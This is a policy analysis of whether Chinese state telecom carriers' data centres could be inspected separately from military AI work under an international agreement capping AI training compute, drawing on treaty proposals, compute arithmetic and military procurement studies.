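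Article 64 of the State Secrets Law covers a category between secret and public information called "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause some harm if leaked. Separate rules govern them, and the ban on processing state secrets on unclassified machines does not apply. Combining data can also make it secret, so organisations must protect collections that amount to a state secret even if the individual records do not. A logistics dataset might therefore lawfully start in an open data hall but belong in a closed one a few months later, as records accumulate. China's State Council presented its tighter data rules as a response to leaks in the era of big data.

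### Models copied after training

A model can also be moved, because training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file can run the model elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Eight H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, could just hold it. Serving many users would take more chips, but the army would need only a tiny fraction of the 10,000 that might have trained the model.

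Separate networks do little to prevent this. Secrecy rules are mainly meant to stop secrets from leaving classified systems, and bringing in a commercial model doesn't release any. The army can then train the model further on classified data, usually with far less computing than the original training required. If the developer has published the weights, the army can download them. Kania and Laskai pointed out in 2021 that open AI platforms in China were available to military users, as American ones were.

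Commercial AI models can be put to military use, as the US armed forces have already shown. Anthropic's Claude became the Defense Department's most widely deployed frontier model, and the US military used it in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to a Congressional Research Service report summarised by Asia Times. An inspector who had visited the data centre where such a model was trained could have accurately reported that a commercial company was doing commercial work there.

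How much this weakens the case for separability depends on the agreement's purpose. If inspectors only need to enter a building without seeing military secrets, it does not matter that the army may later copy a model, because the building never held those secrets. If governments want to limit how powerful any model becomes, inspecting the civilian training run would also cover the army's copy as it stood when training ended. Inspectors would still miss any further training in a closed hall, and any model the army trained on its own machines from the start. If governments want assurance that civilian computing does not strengthen the Chinese military, no inspection of the building can provide it, however well the carrier separates its tenants.

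## The case for inspecting all large AI sites, whoever uses them

Some researchers would drop the distinction between civilian and military use to cover the army's own machines as well. A training run of a given size can produce the same model whoever pays for it, so they would apply the rules to every user of large amounts of computing. Inspectors at a carrier's data centre could then check a tenant's work without first finding out whether the tenant was a bank or an army unit.

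### Rules that follow the chips

The most detailed proposal of this kind comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

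The treaty would cover any cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, the predecessor of the H200. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly based on what an owner could do unmonitored. At half their theoretical speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Such an owner could therefore train small models but would struggle to finish a banned run.

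The draft has no exemption for armed forces. Each government would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared sites and register the location, number and type of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The draft also asks governments to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers. Scher and colleagues compare this with START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty that kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites, because having both at the same sites had blocked a deal in 1964.

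Military and intelligence sites would still be inspected, but less intrusively. At sensitive sites, inspectors would rely more on automated measurements, and foreigners would have less physical access. Scher and colleagues expected some militaries to want no monitoring, but held that the coalition must still confirm that their chips were not doing banned work. If no method could confirm this, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

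As with a military exclusion, a government could relabel a site as sensitive to get easier treatment. But the site's chips would stay on the register, and inspectors would still have some way to check them.

The draft is weaker when the suspect is the United States or China. A challenge inspection would need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are those two countries, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies and on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that spying on work inside a rival's military facilities may not be feasible.

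*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also defines its scope by the amount of computing, though it does not propose a treaty. It examines how states could check compliance with whatever rules they choose for large-scale AI, meaning work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. The chips can be spread over many locations, provided one organisation controls them. The definition does not depend on who the user is, and the party that has to prove its compliance can be a company or a government. A limit on advanced models built for military purposes appears only as one example of a rule that states might want to verify.

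Under this scheme, owners and users of large clusters would confidentially declare what they have and what they do with it. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

- The declared work happened as described.
- The declared work complied with the rules.
- Known data centres did no large undeclared work.
- Nobody had a large hidden cluster.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle address all four points: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that a regime is about as strong as its weakest check, since a government that wants to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught. By that reasoning, a military exclusion would be the weak point of any cap on training, because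 the government would know in advance which machines nobody will check. The technical layers need substantial development before states could rely on them against a determined opponent. The layers that depend on people are closer to ready, but how well they would work is unclear.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose another scheme, under which governments could halt training runs above a set amount of computing. They prefer such a threshold to tests of a model's capabilities because it is objective and regulators can apply it before a dangerous model exists. The main objection, which they acknowledge, is that better algorithms will make any fixed threshold out of date.

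### What an excluded share of computing could train

Whether a military exclusion would defeat a cap on training depends on its size. The time needed to complete a training run is

T = F / (u × s × C)

where F is the number of operations the run needs, C is the country's total computing capacity, s is the share of that capacity that the agreement leaves out, and u is the fraction of its theoretical speed that the hardware achieves in practice.

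In this example, F is 10^26 operations, u is 0.35 and C is 2,185 EFLOPS, the capacity reported for China. If the agreement excludes 1% of that capacity, the excluded machines have a theoretical speed of about 2.2 × 10^19 operations per second. They achieve 35% of this, or about 7.6 × 10^18, so they would need about 13 million seconds, or 151 days, to perform 10^26 operations.

| Excluded share | Equivalent in H100s | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations |
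|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22,000 | 151 days | 15 days |
| 5% | 110,000 | 30 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 221,000 | 15 days | 1.5 days |

An exclusion that sounds minor could therefore leave enough computing to train a very large model within half a year. A single big data centre could hold the 22,000 chips in the first row. The government could also change s by moving more computing into the excluded category after the agreement began.

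These results depend on several assumptions, including the value of u, the fraction of its theoretical speed that a cluster achieves. Scher and colleagues used 50% in their calculations and called it realistic but optimistic. At 50%, the excluded 1% would finish in 106 days, and at 20% it would take 265 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that slow memory or slow links between chips can keep a cluster well below its theoretical speed, which matters most for older chips and clusters not designed for training.

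Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so a figure in EFLOPS also needs to specify the number format. The calculation assumes that China's 2,185 EFLOPS and the 10^26 operations both refer to 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. If the Chinese total counts 8-bit operations, the same chips would typically manage about half as many 16-bit ones, and the run would take about 300 days instead of 151. If it counts 32-bit operations, the chips would manage at least twice as many 16-bit ones, and the run would take 76 days or less. The MIRI draft avoids some of this ambiguity by counting each training run either as its 16-bit equivalent or in the format actually used, whichever gives the higher number.

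The formula also treats the excluded chips as one machine. If the 1% were divided equally among ten military sites that could not work together, each site would need about four years. It is uncertain how well developers can train one model across several data centres. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that anyone will ever train a leading model across something as scattered as home computers, but leave the question open for data centres. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on training methods that work outside monitored facilities, partly to keep such training difficult. An exclusion for many small military clusters would thus be much safer than one for a single large cluster of the same total capacity.

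The figure of 10^26 operations is only illustrative, and T changes in proportion to it. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, which the excluded 1% could perform in six days. A run of 10^27 operations would take the same machines about four years. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, machines that needed 151 days to train a model would need about 50 days to train an equally capable one a year later.

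The formula can also give the largest exclusion an agreement could allow. If governments want a year's warning before anyone completes a run of 10^26 operations, then on the same assumptions the exclusion could be no larger than 0.4% of China's capacity, or about 9,000 H100s. The MIRI draft also requires a year's notice from a country that withdraws. Basing the limit on warning time is better than fixing a percentage, because a 1% exclusion would double in size whenever national capacity doubled.

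The arithmetic describes the fastest case and is not evidence of what the Chinese army has or plans. To match it, the army would have to take all the excluded chips off other work and use them on one job for five months. It would also need the engineers and the data.

Inspecting every large AI site would help only if the inspectors knew about the chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. At 35% of their theoretical speed, 100,000 H100s would complete 10^26 operations in about 33 days. The draft treaty would therefore trace chips from the factory and through sales records, on the theory that even secret government programmes bought most of their chips through traceable channels. China's growing domestic chip industry would make this harder unless inspectors could also monitor its factories.

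### The risk of getting no agreement

The main objection to a universal scope is political. States may never sign an agreement that opens their military sites, which is also why negotiators exclude military AI. A universal scope removes one of the two obstacles in Vaynman and Volpe's framework, because nobody has to tell military computing from civilian computing. But it makes the other worse, because inspectors would enter the places where a government has most to hide.

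The United States would face the same demand as China. A threshold of 16 H100s would cover many small military and intelligence clusters, including some that Scher and colleagues expect to be unrelated to AI. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the draft treaty would also require a government to give the coalition's staff supervised access to the training code and data. Scher and colleagues say the access rules would have to protect classified data, among other material. It is hard to imagine either army agreeing to this now, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

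Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, want military AI brought under control. But they write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that "the timing for AI arms control may not be now", because countries are still deciding what they want from AI in national security. In the meantime they suggest confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits. They also note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Governments are therefore letting limits lapse even in the field where they have the most practice at verifying them.

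Fujimoto and Benz also make the technical objection that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, while AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what military AI systems may do. It is weaker against rules on the amount of computing, since inspectors can count chips and measure power without having to predict how a model will behave.

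Raising the threshold might make a universal scope easier to accept. Baker and colleagues mention that it may be practical to verify only activity on a much larger scale, such as hundreds of thousands of chips. But at 35% of theoretical speed, a site with just under 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, so a threshold that high would be too generous for a cap of 10^26 operations. A site with just under 10,000 would need about 11 months. A threshold of 10,000 would exempt smaller military clusters without requiring a definition of "military", though inspectors would have to watch for several sites working together. Baker and colleagues note that small models are often enough for narrow tasks, so much military AI might fall below this threshold.

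The purpose of an agreement should determine how much coverage governments give up to reach it. Trager and colleagues proposed common standards for civilian AI, which could reduce accidents and misuse even if military AI were exempt. But a single exempt site could defeat a cap on training. A government that kept to the cap while its rival trained a larger model at an exempt site might be worse off than with no agreement.

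The MIRI proposal by Scher and colleagues also includes a slower route, which begins with joint declarations and continues with yearly confidential disclosures between Washington and Beijing about the location and capacity of data centres. This is close to what Fujimoto and Benz recommend, and it would give both governments some idea of how much computing an exclusion would leave out before they had to decide whether to allow one.

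### Checking known military sites separately

Aarne and Petrie consider a middle option between excluding military sites and inspecting everything. They propose adding a processor to AI chips that could certify facts about the work, such as the size of a training run, without revealing the data. A government could put these chips in particular military data centres and leave the rest of its computers alone. Those data centres could have no outside network connection and release only a short statement that their work complied with the agreed rules. Aarne and Petrie think this might be even more important for international verification than checking commercial sites.

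Aarne and Petrie consider the reverse of civilian-only inspection, a regime that would start with military sites and might leave civilian ones out. They say it could work where each state trusts its own intelligence agencies to find all of the other's relevant military facilities. Civilian chips would need checking too if a dangerous military use did not require a recognisable facility, or if an army could move the forbidden work to commercial machines. In that case, they suggest, chips in civilian data centres could carry the same processors to show that nobody was using the chips for the forbidden work.

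But the processors could not identify military work. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip could hardly detect whether it was steering a drone, let alone whether the drone was carrying parcels or bombs. It could certify the size of a training run or the presence of certain types of data, so rules for civilian sites would have to concern the computing work itself, as in the universal proposals. A government could also stop providing the statements at any time, and the other side's main remedy would be to stop providing its own.

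Military-civil fusion makes the condition about intelligence hard to meet in China. A foreign intelligence agency may find a data centre inside an army base, but a few racks the army rents in a carrier's data centre look like any other customer's from outside. If the army does a substantial amount of its computing that way, inspecting only known military sites would miss it, so inspectors would have to cover the carriers' data centres too.

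## What the armed forces and security services buy from the state carriers

Nobody outside China can say how much military and security work runs in the carriers' data centres. Public contracts give a partial view if the reader notes who each customer is and what it bought.

An agreement might treat the armed forces, the police, the intelligence services and the defence industry differently. A military exclusion would most obviously cover the armed forces, which in China include a part-time militia and the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force. The ordinary police are civilian, although some exclusions, like the Chicago Convention's, cover them too. The intelligence services rarely sign public contracts under their own names. The defence industry consists of companies and laboratories, many of which also sell to civilians.

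The type of purchase matters just as much, because the carriers are phone companies as well as landlords.

| Purchase | Where the customer's computing happens | What an inspector might meet in the carrier's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Phone lines and fibre links | On the customer's premises | Network equipment only |
| Upkeep of the customer's own equipment room | On the customer's premises | Nothing |
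| Space for the customer's own machines | In the carrier's building | A locked area that the carrier's staff may not control |
| Rented servers or AI chips | In the carrier's building, on the carrier's machines | Military work in the same hall as other tenants' |

Of the purchases in the table, only rented space and rented machines affect whether a declared site is separable. But published accounts of the carriers' security customers often call all of these purchases "services", so a contract with an army unit could be for space in a data centre or for a few hundred phone lines.

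### Who supplies the army with AI

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has assembled what it believes is the largest public dataset on the Chinese army's AI purchases. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 military award notices for AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. They searched procurement documents for Chinese keywords, then classified the results with both a longer keyword list and a language model. A person decided where the two disagreed. They define "AI-related" broadly, including drones, training simulators and data processing.

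The notices named 1,560 winning organisations. McFaul and colleagues credited subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies and looked closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Total published value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
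| Companies that report no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

(The number of contracts for state-owned companies is worked back from their average value and the share of notices that gave no price.)

McFaul and colleagues do not mention any of the three carriers in their discussion of suppliers, and none can have been among the top fifteen contract winners. The eleven state-owned companies and defence-linked research bodies in that group were seven arms conglomerates, three universities with close military links and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Academy and its institutes won 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a maker of military radars, won 90. A carrier could still be among the other 33 state-owned companies in the table, or among the more than 1,200 organisations that won a single contract.

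The search was also better at finding companies that sell AI than companies that rent out servers or space for them. The first keyword list includes "algorithm", "neural network" and "graphics processor", but "server" and "cloud platform" appear only on the longer list used for sorting. The search would probably miss an army unit's notice for renting ordinary servers or rack space unless the notice also contained one of the AI terms. The study is therefore good evidence that the carriers are not major suppliers of AI products to the army, but weak evidence about whether they rent computers to it.

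The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, which is small next to China's military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. A single China Telecom order for 40,000 servers in June 2026 was worth $1.7 billion (Liu 2026, *Huawei partners win big as China Telecom snaps up servers for self-reliance*). At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $535.5 million would have bought about 17,000 H100s, fewer than the 22,000 that make up 1% of China's reported capacity. An average contract with a private company would have bought five. Most of the money went on other things. If the army has a large training cluster, it almost certainly paid for it through classified contracts or through the arms conglomerates' own budgets.

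### Army contractors as tenants

The defence industry may bring more military work into the carriers' data centres than the army does directly. About 208 of the 243 private suppliers had less than $10 million in registered capital, the amount that shareholders have committed to a company. Firms this small seldom own large clusters, so those that train models for the army may well rent the machines. The carrier's records would then name the software company as the tenant and would not mention the army.

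Some of these suppliers do no other work that an outsider would call military. East China Normal University, which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's tracker of Chinese universities rated as low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. The same code could guide a delivery robot, so an inspector who saw it running on rented chips would have no reason to connect it with the army unless they knew about the contract.

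The big arms conglomerates are more likely to have their own machines. Their research institutes won 121 contracts worth $132.9 million, more than half the published value of contracts won by state-owned companies. One institute, the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronic Engineering, won a $5.1 million contract for a system to gather and use large amounts of data. In December 2022 the US government put the institute on its Entity List, which bars American companies from exporting to listed organisations without a licence. American officials said it had been developing, making and acquiring AI chips for the Chinese military.

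### What the army asks for

In a companion study, *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the military published in the same two years. Most of the requests they analysed were for software, such as systems to track ships, fuse data from different sensors or help commanders make decisions. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines often only three to six months, which they took as a sign of experimentation. They could not tell which products the military went on to use.

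Some requests concerned computing. The army wanted storage and computing resources to model ocean conditions, which helps detect submarines. It also wanted advanced chips designed by Nvidia and AMD, and asked suppliers to install language models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. Asking for chips suggests that the army means to own the machines, though a rented cluster could meet a request for "computing resources". Probasco and colleagues did not report where any of this equipment would go, and left the requests for chips to a later paper. They also cited no individual documents, which are sensitive and no longer online, so other researchers cannot look up a delivery address.

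One request was for visitor terminals at a military site that could exchange information in real time with the private mobile network of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. If part of such a shared system ran in a carrier's data centre, the inspectors could not treat it as purely military or purely police work.

The National University of Defense Technology, a military university in Changsha, seems to run its own cloud, with more than one network. In one of two notices published in July 2025, it sought developers for a teaching platform and a data analysis system (National University of Defense Technology, 2025). Their software had to run on Chinese hardware and operating software, in whatever environment the university provided. In the other notice, the university requested upgrades to its admissions system, its cloud platform software and a mechanism for exchanging data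 between networks. It brings in outside programmers, who learn the detailed coding standards only after signing a confidentiality agreement.

This is consistent with an army that prefers to run its own computing. But these systems are for teaching and administration at one university, and "the environment provided by the purchaser" could in principle be rented.

### China Telecom's customers in Xinjiang

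The most detailed public account of a carrier's security customers is *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), published in May by C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates conflict and security. It covers Xinjiang, the region in China's far west where the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs. Kondi, a C4ADS analyst, looked for mentions of data centres in about 420,000 projects that authorities in the region had approved. China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary operates at least four data centres, in Aksu, Urumqi, Hami and Korla.

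The subsidiary has several contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the four categories of security user. The Corps is a paramilitary organisation that answers directly to the central government. It also runs cities, farms and companies, and provides schools and policing in the areas it controls. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Canada and Australia have sanctioned it over the persecution of Uyghurs.

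Its purchases from China Telecom are more mundane, and any Chinese province might make similar ones. Under one contract, China Telecom agreed to build a dedicated facility for the servers of the Corps' statistics bureau and maintain it for four years. Under another, it looks after the equipment room of the education bureau and its subordinate units, including vocational schools, for a year. The largest contract, worth about 7.6 million yuan ($1.1 million), pays for new server racks and network links for a medical insurance platform. Nothing in Kondi's description of these purchases involves AI chips or military work.

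The Corps is still not an ordinary customer. Kondi notes that vocational schools in the region have played a part in forced labour, and describes one Corps school that ordered a system to track students' meals, movements and curfews by face recognition. Such surveillance can take little computing. The order was for 15 face recognition terminals and ten desktop computers with consumer graphics cards, far below the size of cluster that an AI agreement would cover. Inspections aimed at large AI sites would miss this system, wherever the machines were.

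The evidence on the armed forces and the intelligence services is thinner. Using WireScreen, a commercial database on Chinese companies, Kondi found that China Telecom Xinjiang serves more than 21 other organisations, including the military and intelligence services. One customer is listed only as "A Unit", a label that Chinese authorities generally use for military or intelligence bodies. Kondi says these are not strictly data centre contracts and treats them as signs of risk. "A Unit" might be renting a data hall in Urumqi or paying for broadband.

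Kondi also lists defence contractors that supply the subsidiary, building its transmission lines and managing its security. One of them, China Telecom Digital Intelligence Technology, carries the parent company's name. The contracts show that China Telecom gives construction and security work to companies with defence business, which is a concern for anyone worried about spying, but they are not evidence that its data centres run military workloads.

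Kondi concludes that Western companies cannot cleanly separate the commercial side of China Telecom Xinjiang from the state. That is a reasonable conclusion for a company deciding whether to sell it equipment. An inspector, however, would need information about particular halls, and the report does not link any security customer to one of the four sites. Kondi also warns against generalizing from the case studies. Xinjiang is heavily policed and is not one of the eight official hubs of East Data, West Computing, so a carrier's site there probably has more security customers than one in Guizhou.

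Elsewhere, the clearest known link between a carrier and the army is still China Telecom's 2017 agreement with the Eastern Theater Command, which does not identify any particular building.

### The carriers' ordinary government business

The carriers' contracts with civilian agencies are much easier to trace. Shanghai's Huangpu District Data Bureau used an open tender to award China Telecom's Shanghai branch a 2026 contract for government cloud services and data centre space. The administration of Shanghai's bonded zones has a contract with the same branch to lease cloud and computing servers for a year from September 2026. That contract sets a security grade and requires state-approved encryption.

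These contracts show that Chinese officials routinely rent computing from carriers, which makes it more plausible that security bodies do the same. But such contracts may not help locate the servers. The bonded zone contract, which covers customs and visitor services, gives the project's location as the business district the system will serve. A redacted military contract is unlikely to identify the building where the servers are kept.

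Contract titles can also mislead. In 2025, Beijing's urban management enforcement bureau signed a 3.86 million yuan contract for China Telecom to run 563 sets of a mobile enforcement service. The bureau's officers deal with matters such as street trading and are separate from the police, so a quick search for "law enforcement" would wrongly count the contract as police work.

The phrase "government cloud" covers two arrangements. In its notice *中国电信天翼云独家荣获“可信云2013-2014年度政务云服务奖”* (2014) ("China Telecom's Tianyi Cloud wins government cloud award"), China Telecom Tianyi Cloud offered officials a choice between its shared national data centres and a private cloud built near the customer. A police force that chose the private cloud might never share a data hall with other tenants. The carrier could record income from both as cloud revenue in its accounts.

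### Carrier employees in the militia

The armed forces also draw on the carriers' staff. China's militia consists of civilians who keep their jobs and serve part-time under the joint leadership of local governments and the army. *Mobilizing Cyber Power* (Green, 2025), a study of 136 militia units that specialise in computer networks, found that communications support units typically come from state telecom companies such as China Telecom and China Unicom. Universities supply most of the units that train to attack and defend networks.

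In 2022, officials in Qihe, a county in Shandong province, asked a local China Mobile branch to form a platoon to maintain and repair network equipment. A unit in one part of Hanzhong, in Shaanxi province, drew members from China Telecom, a China Mobile subsidiary, local colleges and the police force's cybersecurity division. These groups are small; in that part of Hanzhong, only 29 of 1,033 militia members had network attack or defence roles. Green calls the findings a snapshot because local offices set up and disband units at short notice.

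Because of militia membership, some of the engineers who show inspectors round a data centre may also take orders from the army, and their presence would help the army take over the site quickly in a crisis. Their membership does not show what the machines are doing. A supermarket's database is still a civilian workload if a technician at the site spends a few weeks a year practising emergency repairs.

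The militia is legally part of China's armed forces, so a military exclusion for sites where members of the armed forces work could let Beijing withdraw almost any carrier site from inspection. Negotiators could avoid this by defining the exclusion by workload or tenant.

### The supercomputing centres

Civilian and military customers appear to have shared China's national supercomputing centres for years, which makes the centres a useful comparison with the carriers, although the carriers do not own them. In 2015 the US Commerce Department put the centres in Tianjin, Guangzhou and Changsha on the Entity List, along with the National University of Defense Technology, which had built the Tianjin and Guangzhou machines. It believed the computers were being used for nuclear weapons work. In 2021 it added the centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, saying they were involved in building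 supercomputers for the military.

The Tianjin supercomputing centre has about 6,000 clients, including scientific and defence organisations, according to Paganini's *The alleged breach of China's National Supercomputing Center* (2026). In early 2026 a hacker claimed to have stolen more than 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data from it, including files on aircraft and missiles. Specialists who looked at samples for CNN thought they were consistent with the centre's work. But according to Fliegerfaust's *Tianjin supercomputer breach*, neither the specialists nor CNN could verify the full collection or where every file came from.

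If the files are genuine, they weaken one of the better arguments for separability, that an army worried about secrecy will keep its work off shared machines. Defence organisations would have put sensitive work on a computer that thousands of others used, despite the risk of theft, and then had it stolen. But a theft on that scale might persuade them to stop using shared machines.

The Tianjin case is only partly comparable to the carriers. In the 2010s a Chinese laboratory that wanted to simulate airflow over a missile had few machines to choose from, and a national supercomputer was the natural choice. AI work runs on chips that many companies now rent out, and a defence laboratory can also buy its own. The Tianjin case suggests that Chinese defence bodies will share machines when they need to, but we can infer little from it about how often they rent from China Mobile.

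### Records that would answer the question

CSET could remove some of the uncertainty without Beijing's help by searching the military procurement notices it already holds from 2023 and 2024 for the carriers and their subsidiaries. It could also add "server", "cloud platform" and "rack rental" to the first keyword list. These searches would show whether the military openly rents computing from the carriers, and roughly how much it pays.

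The military's procurement website also publishes notices naming suppliers the military has punished. The threat intelligence group Natto Thoughts used these notices to find that the military had suspended or barred more than a dozen leading cybersecurity companies since 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Top Cybersecurity Firms Hit by Mounting Military Procurement Bans*. If a notice named a state carrier, that would be good evidence that the carrier had sought the military's business.

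Inspectors would need the carrier's own records to connect a customer with a building. The most useful would be a register for each declared site, listing every tenant, the hall it uses, the dates, and whether it rents space or machines. Inspectors could compare the register with known army suppliers, starting with the 1,560 that CSET identified. A match would give them a reason to ask about a tenant, but it would not prove that the tenant was doing military work there, since many of these suppliers have mostly civilian customers.

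Finding no matches would be weaker evidence, because classified contracts are not announced publicly. For these contracts, the best record is probably the one China's secrecy officials keep of approved classified systems and registered secret rooms. Beijing could confirm whether any of them were inside a declared site without disclosing their purpose. This check would cover army units and defence companies that follow the rules, but an intelligence agency renting ordinary servers through a front company would appear in neither the public notices nor the secrecy officials' records.

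## Whether one data centre can be inspected when work moves across the national network

A register of tenants helps an inspector only if each tenant's work stays in the hall where the carrier registered it. Planners of China's national computing network want customers to request computing without having to think about where the machines are, while software chooses the site. A declared site could then run a hospital's workload in the morning and an army contractor's in the afternoon, so an inspector's certificate for the building would be out of date within hours.

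### East Data, West Computing

The Chinese government launched the East Data, West Computing project in February 2022 and named eight regions as computing hubs. Four serve the crowded areas around Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Chengdu, and the other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. In 2023 the government added the goal of linking the country's computing into one network. A top-level decision in April 2026 listed that network with water, power and telecommunications among six national infrastructure networks, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

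The programme has spread work across the country but concentrated the buildings in eight hubs. *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (People's Daily, 2026) reported that these hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026. Qingyang, a city in Gansu, had no large server halls in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110 EFLOPS, and officials expected over 200 by the end of 2026. Because of this concentration, inspectors could reach most of the country's AI computing capacity by visiting a few places.

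National computing capacity reached 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, and MIIT aims for 9,800 by 2030, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Meeting that target would take growth of about 40% a year. Capacity was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to a government report cited in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), so it grew by more than a third in six months. Some of this growth may come from better counting, because the government was surveying data centres and connecting provinces to a monitoring platform over the same period.

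The carriers own or rent less of this capacity than their prominence suggests. In March 2026 China Mobile had 92.5 EFLOPS, China Telecom 91 and China Unicom 45, according to Ning's *China's Big Three Telcos Shift Spending Focus to Computing Power*. Together they had about 14% of the national figure for the end of 2025. The totals for China Mobile and China Telecom include machines they lease from others, so a carrier's customer may be using a building that the carrier does not own and that a list of carrier-owned sites would miss.

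The carriers matter more as operators of the network, because they own the long-distance lines between the hubs and run their own scheduling platforms. China Mobile's subsidiary in Hubei province has 27 city-level data centres and 42 computing nodes, some still under construction. It also uses its platform to manage other owners' idle machines.

### How a job reaches a distant hall

MIIT set out the intended procedure in a 2026 plan, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* ("Construction plan for national computing interconnection nodes"). A company selling computing capacity registers at a regional service centre, receives a unique code for its machines and files the code with a national node. A customer sends a request to the service centre, whose software searches the registered capacity for suitable machines and a network route to them. A reseller, which may be a cloud company or a carrier, then distributes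 the job and makes sure it runs.

A product manager for China Mobile's scheduling platform told People's Daily that urgency, budget and chip type determine where a job should go. Remote surgery needs machines close by, but model training and film rendering can tolerate delay and run on cheaper machines in the west. The jobs that an agreement on AI training would cover are therefore among the most likely to be sent to distant data centres.

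When a customer buys computing through a reseller, the data centre that runs the job may know only the reseller's name, so even a company that inspectors would recognise as an army supplier might not appear on the site's list of tenants.

### How much of this works today

Software has for years assigned jobs to whichever machines are free within a single company's cloud. The national network is meant to do the same across companies and provinces, but that capability is much less advanced.

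In January 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under MIIT, reported in *算力互联网体系架构研究报告* ("Research report on the architecture of the computing internet") that users still struggled to find computing in another region or company, move work to it and use it well. The existing networks were separate, some serving one industry and others one region. In April CAICT added that mismatched chips and network bottlenecks were holding the industry back.

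MIIT has built the national node and approved 17 regional ones, and China has more than 70 high-speed channels between hubs and other key regions. But in 2026 Shanghai's economic and telecom authorities were still inviting companies to build the nodes for particular industries. MIIT's 2025 *算力互联互通行动计划* ("Action plan for computing interconnection") calls for a largely complete set of standards by the end of 2026 and standardised connections for most publicly offered computing by 2028.

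An MIIT platform also includes an online marketplace with more than 10,000 registered business users and about 2,000 products. It seems closer to a shop than to an automatic scheduler, because customers pick products from suppliers. The National Data Administration, a separate government agency, runs a trial monitoring and scheduling platform at a laboratory in Shenzhen. More than 20 scheduling bodies had joined it by late August 2026, according to *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026), a report by the business news outlet Yicai (第一财经). No single scheduler therefore has records that would show where every job ran. The China Mobile manager told People's Daily that it was still undecided whether the network needed a unified scheduling authority.

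The best evidence of actual pooling comes from a network of supercomputing centres. One of the programme's engineers told 环球网, a Chinese news site, that the network connects more than 30 centres and that a user draws on about three at once on average. So some customers already spread their work over several buildings, though using three centres is far short of a system in which a job could run anywhere in China.

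Suppliers also have some choice about joining. In 2026, Shanghai's data bureau asked companies to apply if they wanted the city's platform to schedule their computing, and required those that joined to report the type and scale of their machines. An operator that wanted to reserve a hall for one customer could leave it out of the pool.

### The 2 trillion yuan plan

In June 2026 Reuters (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Beijing was preparing to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. The carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, along with other state firms, would run most of them and keep them connected, and at least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would be Chinese. The plan was still in early discussion. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* reports that the network would be ready by 2028 instead of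 2030 and that government debt would provide most of the money.

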